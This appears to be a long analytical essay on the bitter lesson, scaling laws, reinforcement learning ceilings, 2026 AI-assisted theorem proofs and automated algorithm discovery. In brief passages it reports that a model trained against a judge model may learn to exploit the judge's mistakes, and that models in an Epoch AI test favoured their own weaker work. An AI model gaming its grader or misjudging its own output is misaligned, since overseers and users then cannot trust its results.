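Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, before Sutton's essay appeared. He said Sutton's hypothesis was basically the same. Amodei argued that clever new techniques matter very little. He listed seven things that do matter: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at very large scale, and two factors related to numerical stability.

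Both hypotheses give little weight to cleverness, but they differ over data. Two of Amodei's seven factors concern data, and for language models that data has mostly been human writing. His list also leaves much of the work to people, who must choose the data and the objective.

Breadth of data is important to Amodei's account of why scaling works. GPT-1 learned from a fairly narrow collection of literary text and did not generalize well. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, and he noticed that models had begun to do things nobody had taught them. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, a model could continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

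He also reports that performance on many kinds of RL tasks is log-linear in training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If the first tenfold increase raised a score from 40 to 50, the next would raise it to 60 but require ten times as much training. The gains are predictable, but they quickly become expensive unless computation gets cheaper or algorithms improve.

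In February 2026 Amodei gave a 90% probability to having what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt about the technology concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. By June he had written, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), that scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them and that one or two more years of scaling would probably be enough. That evidence supports extending the curves, but it doesn't show which point on a curve corresponds to general AI. Sutton compares kinds of methods without saying how far any of them will go, so his essay doesn't identify that point either.

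### Clune's extension

Clune cites Sutton for the claim that simple algorithms able to use massive computation tend to win, and adds that AI-GAs are such algorithms. He also goes further than Sutton, whose vision example ends with networks that still build in convolution. Clune lists convolution among the building blocks that an algorithm should discover or replace.

Later developments support Sutton's view more than Clune's. Transformers assume much less about images than convolutional networks do, so their success in vision shows that even convolution was partly dispensable, but people found this replacement without an architecture search. The wording of Sutton's essay is also narrower than Clune's proposal. Sutton wants "our methods" to search for good approximations of the world, which leaves researchers to design those methods.

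The two men also differ on how well people will understand the machines. Clune thinks an AI-GA would probably produce a mind whose workings nobody understood, and he wants people to pursue the manual route as well, partly because building something is a good way to understand it. Sutton describes the arrival of AI as a move from replication to design. People can have children without knowing how intelligence works, but he expects us to understand designed minds and therefore be able to change them deliberately. His picture of progress is closer to engineering than to evolution, though he doesn't object to automating the designer's job, since he expects designed minds to design others.

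### Agents that learn from experience

Sutton doubts that language models are the kind of system his essay recommends. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen as a result. He also argued that they have no goal in the world, so they have no standard for telling a right action from a wrong one. Patel replied that a model does predict the next token. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

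This is a fair description of pretraining but a poor one of the RL that follows, in which a verifier checks whether an answer is right. Patel cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case. Its rules are known in advance, while how the physical world behaves has to be learned. His objection is therefore strongest for empirical subjects and for learning after release. Most deployed models can use new information in their context, but their weights stay fixed.

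In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton divide AI's recent history into an era of simulation, in which agents mastered games, and an era of human data, in which language models gained breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect a third era to combine that breadth with the ability to discover knowledge. Its agents would learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and plan using their own models of what their actions cause.

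These agents would also get their rewards from the consequences of their actions. Today an expert may judge a cake recipe by reading it, and an agent trained on such judgments can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. A grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake. For a broader goal like getting fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward. The agent would maximize this reward, and an outer process would adjust how the measurements are combined to keep the user satisfied.

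This is a form of meta-learning, but the overall plan is not an AI-GA. Sutton's agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception system, and a model of what actions lead to. People specify these parts, and the environment is the world. Under the classification used here, his agent would come from a hand-designed pipeline, although one very different from a language model's.

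### One reward in a rich world

Silver and Sutton also mention a hypothesis they put forward with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in *Reward is Enough* (2021). According to this hypothesis, intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximizing reward, without a separate reward for each ability, because even a simple goal may require many skills in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel rewarded only for getting nuts would have to recognize trees, climb them, remember where it had buried food and keep other squirrels away from it.

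If this is right, general AI doesn't need open-ended search, because the objective can stay fixed and the variety comes from the world instead of an environment generator. Clune would reply that a fixed objective is likely to be deceptive, as it was for the walkers that trained directly on POET's hard courses and learned to stop at the obstacles.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that an obstacle course is hardly a rich world. They could also point out that Silver and Sutton say only that a single reward may be enough if an agent optimizes it "with great effectiveness", which those walkers did not. But the second reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since anyone could blame any failure on poor optimization. It also doesn't explain how to build a learner that optimizes so well, which is the problem Clune's stepping stones are meant to solve.

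Sutton's own answer to distant rewards is temporal-difference learning, which he helped invent. The value function V predicts the final outcome, and each step produces a learning signal

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is any immediate reward, s is the situation before the step and s′ the one after it. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, captures a piece and now puts its chance at 70%. There is no reward yet, but δ is +0.2, so the program immediately reinforces the capture. Sutton says that progress toward a ten-year goal, such as building a company, can reward the steps along the way in the same manner.

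The value function still needs a signal to learn from. If V starts at zero and no attempt has ever reached the goal, δ stays at zero too, so the learner can't tell a promising step from a useless one. Sutton would add a reward for the agent's growing understanding of its environment. This probably helps, but it also weakens the contrast with open-endedness, because an agent rewarded for understanding will look for things that are both new and learnable.

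### Is human text built-in knowledge?

Sutton's essay supports both answers to the question of whether pretraining on web text builds in human knowledge. In the speech recognition example, he counts learning from huge training sets among the general methods that succeeded, and those sets consisted of human speech. By that standard, web text is data to learn from rather than built-in human knowledge. But he also says that agents should not contain what people have discovered, and a pretrained model contains a great deal of it.

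In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but he expects the finite supply of human writing to hold them back. He also considers them an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

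A more useful question is whether human effort must grow with computation. People had already written most of the web before anyone trained a model on it, so developers could scale up for years with little extra human effort. The material OpenAI gets from experienced professionals is closer to what Sutton warned against, because each additional page takes someone's time. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, is at the other extreme. It started with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

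It is harder to say whether synthetic data fits the bitter lesson. Sutton calls it "a big mistake", and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, asks who would generate it if the engineers at all the big laboratories went on vacation. Javed says experts would have to work out what the right data looked like before they could use synthetic data to train a drone to navigate by echoes, whereas the drone could learn by flying. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting simulators that didn't match the road.

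He is right that people currently choose how to generate the data. But once they have chosen, a model can write trillions of tokens, as one did for K2-Horizon, so human effort grows much more slowly than the dataset. The objection is stronger for simulators, which people have to do more work on whenever they turn out to be inaccurate in an important way.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about whether human text is a good starting point. Patel argued that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, which gives RL something to reinforce. Sutton accepted that this could work in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to people with more scalable methods. His best example is AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge.

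Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch, though, because even a game of random moves ends with a winner, so a new player gets feedback from the start. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, and almost none would solve a programming task. AlphaProof, one of the main examples in Silver and Sutton's own paper, began with human proofs. For tasks at which a beginner almost never succeeds, the evidence favors Patel's view.

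### Is a hand-built search human design?

Clune faces the same difficulty with evolutionary algorithms. People wrote all of POET's rules, and he accepts that researchers may have to supply some of an AI-GA's ingredients.

Sutton's bitter lesson allows people to write the search algorithm that generates AI, since a general search algorithm is a meta-method. But gradient descent is also a meta-method written by people, so the lesson doesn't settle whether to train one large transformer or run an evolutionary search over many learners. It favors whichever gains more ability from additional computation, which only experiments can show.

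The lesson does count against building domain knowledge into the search. POET's original terrain, for example, held back progress until the researchers replaced it with a more general way of generating landscapes. This resembles the later steps of Sutton's pattern, except that people had to notice the problem and fix it.

Automating the search for a search algorithm only moves the human contribution up a level, because someone still has to write the outermost loop. Clune hopes this loop can be far simpler than what it produces, just as natural selection is far simpler than a brain.

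Sutton's current work goes partly in the same direction. His continual backprop algorithm keeps adding new units with random weights to a network during training, and gradient descent then tests whether they are useful. He thinks ordinary training gradually uses up the variety present at the start. He also wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight, so that new examples leave most of its existing knowledge undisturbed. Javed says developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods, so that the model could learn how to learn along with everything else.

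### Where human knowledge still pays

Some human knowledge is exact, and leaving it out seems wasteful. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behavior of particles on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless there but works once researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in, so Cranmer's example directly conflicts with his advice, at least at the amounts of computation available so far.

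Nielsen also mentions factoring whole numbers, where better algorithms devised by people have contributed far more than faster hardware. He argues that dismissing this example because factoring isn't AI would make the lesson true by definition, since people tend to use the term AI for whatever resists ordinary programming.

*Epistemic Compression* (2026) limits the bitter lesson to stable conditions with plentiful data. It argues that when data are scarce and noisy and conditions keep changing, simple models that encode domain knowledge do better, because more computation mostly amplifies the noise. Sutton agrees that a model with frozen weights will fail in a changing world, but his remedy is for the model to keep learning. That takes time and feedback, and a hospital facing a new disease may have neither, so built-in knowledge is probably the safer choice in that case.

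*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes a developer's knowledge of a domain from a system's specialization in it. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, yet the system still benefits from working only on proteins. If so, the lesson does not support building a single general model.

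Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, concedes that scale will work eventually but complains that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". His prediction that large models would always struggle with novelty is hard to reconcile with the new mathematics they have since produced. His complaint about efficiency has held up better. Amodei himself calls it a puzzle that models need trillions of tokens when people never encounter that many words. He suggests that pretraining is partly like evolution and partly like a person's own learning, and guesses that the difference won't matter in practice.

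Both sides have relied heavily on selected examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) notes that Sutton's argument is historical. His four examples of general methods succeeding don't show how many other general methods used as much computation and failed. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio argue that reliable generalization needs built-in assumptions, but they list candidate assumptions without testing whether current systems already have them.

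Patel raised a different problem. Human design loses because the number of researchers grows much more slowly than computation. If AI systems could do the research, the supply of designers would grow as fast as the supply of chips, and detailed hand-crafting might become worthwhile. Sutton doubted that such systems could teach a successor anything superhuman unless they were already superhuman, and he pointed again to AlphaZero, which did better without a teacher. He then said that the lesson was only an observation about seventy years and might not hold for the next seventy. His first reply addresses AI researchers who pass on knowledge of Go or chemistry, but not those who invent better learning algorithms, which is the kind of work his essay recommends.

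## How far scaled pretraining and reinforcement learning have gone

Which of the two routes will work better is an empirical question that the bitter lesson does not settle. Supporters of scaling claim that continuing to give more computation to human-designed training recipes will be enough to produce general AI, and later superhuman AI, without open-ended search.

The claim that scaling hand-designed training is enough to reach general AI is easy to defend against any evidence. If progress stalls, supporters can ask for ten times as much computation, and if a new technique restarts it, they can count the technique as more hand-designed training. A testable version of the claim would fail if ability leveled off below the human level across a wide range of mental work while computation kept growing. It would also fail if the most capable systems turned out to depend on open-ended search,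 either during training or in the software around the finished model. Open-ended search includes programs that invent their own problems or keep candidates because they are new, but not programs that only make many attempts at one fixed problem.

The claim also has a strict form, in which today's recipes need only more computation, and a looser one, in which researchers can keep revising the recipes by hand.

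### What more pretraining buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the average loss in predicting the next token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

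1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training computation is roughly proportional to model size N times the amount of data D, so a model ten times as large with ten times as much data needs a hundred times as much computation. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.81 for this larger model. The removable part of the loss falls from 0.247 to 0.124, so a hundredfold increase in computation cuts that part in half.

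Scaling laws make the loss of a large training run predictable, but they do not predict which tasks the model will be able to do. A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model predicts text better, and nobody can derive from it whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or run a project. Scaling laws therefore support the forecast that pretraining will keep improving models, but not any particular forecast of when it will produce general AI.

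### The supply of text

The same formula shows why a shortage of data would matter. If Chinchilla's developers had spent the hundredfold increase entirely on a larger model and kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the removable loss would have fallen only to 0.181. With that much data, no model, however large, could have brought it below 0.163.

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The amounts developers disclose are still far smaller. K2-Horizon's pretraining set contains roughly 5 trillion human-made tokens, less than 2% of the estimated stock. OpenAI gives only a lower bound for GPT-6 Astra,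 and the real total may be much higher.

Existing text has not yet run out, but laboratories already pay professionals to write new material, have models rewrite old documents, and do much more reinforcement learning than they used to. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, released in early 2025. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) estimate that this was 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. By 2026 the later stages of training could use as much computation as pretraining.

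A model can also generate additional training data from the text it already has. Zitong Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), names three limits that people set on today's models: they learn inefficiently from small specialized collections, they depend on a finite stock of human text, and they use only the training algorithms that researchers find. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Yang and his collaborators, describes a way to ease the dependence on human text. They found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection and trained a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. They then used that model to generate a large synthetic collection and pretrained a new model on both collections. Compared with repeating the original text, adding the synthetic documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that a model got from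 twenty times as much unique text.

No stronger model helped write those documents, so the gain can't have come from imitating one. It came from relations between documents, which ordinary pretraining uses poorly because it treats each document separately. But the method can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. It fits into a hand-designed pipeline as one more stage, so the shortage of text has so far given developers no reason to switch to open-ended search.

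### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Pretraining had reliable scaling laws for years before reinforcement learning did. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. In most of their runs, a model with 8 billion parameters practiced on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. The researchers held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps they measured how often the model solved these, allowing 16 attempts at each. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

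R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computation spent, R₀ the score at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which a run has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. In one comparison, the group's own recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. On such a curve, a run that uses three times C_mid has made 90% of its possible gain, and one that uses ten times C_mid has made 99%. Unlimited computation would add only the last 1%.

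Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. The curve also revealed methods that looked good in short runs but would level off at lower performance. Similarly, the K2 Team used extrapolation to reject a data mixture that had looked better in small trials.

ScaleRL's ceiling on the held-out problems was 0.61, so by the formula, extra computation alone would never get the model to solve two thirds of them. That contradicts the strict form of the sufficiency claim, at least for this model and these problems. It doesn't contradict the looser form, because people could raise the ceiling without an automated search over designs. Using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Larger batches and a longer limit on the model's answers also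 raised it. A larger pretrained model helped most clearly, overtaking the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning.

The formula assumes a fixed set of training problems, which is a serious limitation. The performance ceiling might rise a great deal if developers kept adding harder problems, whether people or an algorithm wrote them.

Amodei's report that scores rise by a constant amount for every tenfold increase in training is compatible with a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both the S-shaped law and a straight line to the same training runs, and both account for more than 99% of the variation on average. In mathematics, both predict reliably up to about twice the computation already used, while predictions for coding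 and planning vary more. The plateau typically appears only late in training, at amounts of computation that most research groups can't afford. A developer still on the straight part therefore can't tell from the scores alone how far away the ceiling is.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Because a larger pretrained model raises the ceiling so much, reinforcement learning may mainly bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

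pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning improved models' results when they had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern appeared in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

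An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has made the model four times as good at answering on the first try, but the model has almost stopped using the approach that solves problem B.

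With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found that, for most of these problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found the pattern in coding, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on tasks that included mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. To keep the model from narrowing too early, they limited how far it could drift from a reference version and periodically replaced the reference with a newer one. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the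 starting model had been weak. It sometimes shrank where the starting model was already strong, including in some mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found.

So the two studies are compatible. Short training on familiar kinds of problem makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar kinds can give it new abilities. Neither study settles what happens in a frontier model. ProRL's model is tiny by current standards, and before ProRL it had already been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's much stronger R1.

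Yang's thesis leans toward pretraining as the source, discussing it as "the foundation of capability" after a study of how few examples a model needs to learn to reason. That work began with *s1* (2025), in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 27% to 57%, partly because of a trick that forces the model to think for longer. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so it must have had most of the knowledge already. But the solutions came from a stronger Google model, and they may have taught the smaller model a way of working it would not have found by itself.

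The sufficiency claim doesn't depend on this dispute because it concerns the whole pipeline, which could still lead to general AI if pretraining supplies the abilities and reinforcement learning only makes them dependable. The dispute matters more for what happens once developers run short of human text for training. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, they will need another source of new ones, and open-ended search becomes a stronger candidate.

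### Longer tasks

The more steps a task has, the more an agent's ability to finish it depends on its reliability at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries. At 99.99% per step, it will finish about nine times in ten.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured this kind of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached about seven hours by December 2026. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more,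 so progress has at least kept up with the trend.

Some runs last much longer. In August 2026, Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the work took about eleven days and left no step unproved. Andrew Wiles had completed the original proof in the 1990s, so Claude didn't have to discover the main ideas, but it had to fill in an enormous number of details that human authors leave to the reader and keep them all consistent.

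### What produced the 2026 proofs

Proving new theorems is a harder test, and in the second half of 2026 AI systems proved several that mathematicians had expected to wait decades for. How much these results support the sufficiency claim depends on how the systems found the proofs. A system may use a plain agent loop, in which a model works on the problem, uses tools, reads the results and tries again. Or it may use a population search, in which an outer program keeps many candidate solutions, varies them and selects among them. A single prompt can start either, so a system that ran without human steering may still have used a population search.

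A large group of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agent launched, according to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Across all the problems they attempted, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. So many communicating agents resemble a research community more than a single mathematician, but they shared a fixed goal, and the scale came from more computation rather than a new principle of search.

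In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave faster methods for two problems than many theorists had assumed possible. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers and n³ for a network of n points. The new methods lower those exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, this reduces n² by only about 1%, before counting any extra overhead, so the result is important for theory, not practice.

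Claude found the underlying algorithm, and the two authors then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Both problems reduce to calculating certain entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. A fast method published by Don Coppersmith in 1982 calculates every entry, while Claude's algorithm skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. This works because of special properties of an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

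The discovery relied on a great deal of human work. Researchers had spent years proving that 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to this one problem, mostly to show how hard it must be. Once Claude had a fast algorithm for it, the same reductions gave fast algorithms for all the others. People had laid these stepping stones for a different purpose, and a model trained on the human record could use them without an open-ended search of its own.

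In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one on most random inputs. The startup's research system ran an Anthropic model that is not public. The result therefore came from both the model and the software around it, and how much credit each deserves depends on how the software organized the search.

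The Riemann hypothesis had the least automated solution. The hypothesis specifies where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies the best possible bounds on the number of primes up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

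Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of their work together. Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An older proof of a related theorem, by Sergei Stepanov, counts how many times a function vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count. The ideas from the simplified setting led the two to try to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for a sum of length X.

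According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column of November 24, this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an earlier Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence that the models can work alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous.

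Advocates of open-endedness can also find some support in Alpöge's part. He chose the simplified setting and saw that it might lead to further progress, and their methods try to automate that kind of judgment. Progress was also indirect. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros proved to be in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%, but said it did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Alpöge's timeline starts instead with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6. An intermediate result from a competitor's model was therefore more useful than a large improvement on the obvious measure of progress.

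Even so, all these systems worked toward a target that people had set in advance, and their designers didn't need an algorithm that generated its own problems or rewarded novelty. The proofs support the looser sufficiency claim for mathematics. They also weaken the idea that ambitious goals are always deceptive, although human mathematicians had already done well over a century of preparatory work. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the many published results that the Lean proof uses.

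### Borrowed methods and weak judgment

The search for record-breaking elliptic curves is a less impressive case. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years to reach. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But these searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta noted in its November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

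These searches borrowed a method, but so did Elkies and a colleague, who set the previous record in 2024 by building on the same technique. The 3SUM algorithm also started from a human method, but Claude changed how that method worked, whereas most of the improvement in the curve searches came from applying the old technique more intensively. These cases suggest that current models can extend a human idea quite far, but there is much less evidence that they can start a new line of research without one.

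All of these results also come from a field with an unusually good verifier. Williams (2026) raises the possibility in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and code. For example, a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Such tasks are harder to train for because they have no equivalent of a proof checker. Developers can use a second model as the judge, but Yang and colleagues warn that its scores are only a proxy for the real goal, and that the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

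For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and operations and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models, however, reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center.

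The test is small and reflects one employer's standards, but its details are more informative than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. More computation can reduce the reliance on first attempts, because a developer can have a model try a hundred approaches instead of one. A person or a model must then choose among the results, and a model that prefers its own weaker work will often choose badly. The same weakness would affect an open-ended search that used such a model to decide which results were interesting enough to keep.

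## Automated search for architectures, learning rules and training code

A search for better training methods can be guided by a measurement, such as the time a small model takes to reach a given loss, instead of a model's judgment. Several groups have built such searches since 2025. Some can change only a learning rule or a short piece of chip-level code, while others can rewrite an entire training script.

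### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Clune hoped that algorithms would discover learning algorithms. The strongest example so far is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev, Silver and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*.

In ordinary RL, people decide what an agent should predict, usually how much reward to expect, and write the loss equation used to adjust its predictions and policy. A DiscoRL agent makes additional predictions with no assigned meaning, and a neural network called the meta-network replaces the equation. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by this shared rule. The program then estimates the agents' performance and calculates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network's weights so that agents trained with it perform better.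 After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in other environments.

Disco57, a learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games, beat earlier hand-designed rules on those games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86, on the usual Atari scale where a human player scores 1. Because the rule was discovered on these games, tests in other environments are more informative. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments not used to discover it. Adding them to the discovery process produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Oh and colleagues tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rule improved as the environments used for discovery became more numerous,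 varied and difficult, so a good environment generator might also help to discover better learning rules.

The unassigned predictions turned out to be useful. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how random the agent's own choices would become.

DiscoRL weakens two of Byrnes's objections to automated design. Its learning rule is a neural network, which can express a far wider range of rules than the earlier search he criticized. He also assumed that each slow trial yields only a score, but a meta-gradient shows how to change every weight in the meta-network. Calculating the meta-gradient requires tracing the rule's effect through the agents' learning, though, and Oh and colleagues needed several techniques to make this computationally practical even for game-playing agents. Language-model developers such as the K2 Team still use learning rules that people wrote.

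### Savings inside Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, has slightly sped up the training of a frontier model. It prompts Gemini models to rewrite a program, tests the new versions with automated evaluators, and includes some of the better ones in later prompts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This sped up one of Gemini's kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

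The overall saving is much smaller than the kernel's speedup because the kernel accounts for only part of the work. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving means it originally took up roughly 5% of training time. That saving is worth a lot of money on a frontier run but is small compared with other sources of progress. When effective computation grows almost elevenfold a year, it grows by 1% in about a day and a half.

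The faster kernel computes the same products, so it shortens training without changing how the model learns, and the result is easy to check. Google's engineers also verified that a circuit AlphaEvolve had modified for a future AI chip still worked correctly before they accepted it. By the following year, Google was using algorithms optimized by the system across critical parts of its infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

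### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change would be an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, with Clune as one of the senior authors) replaces them with tests.

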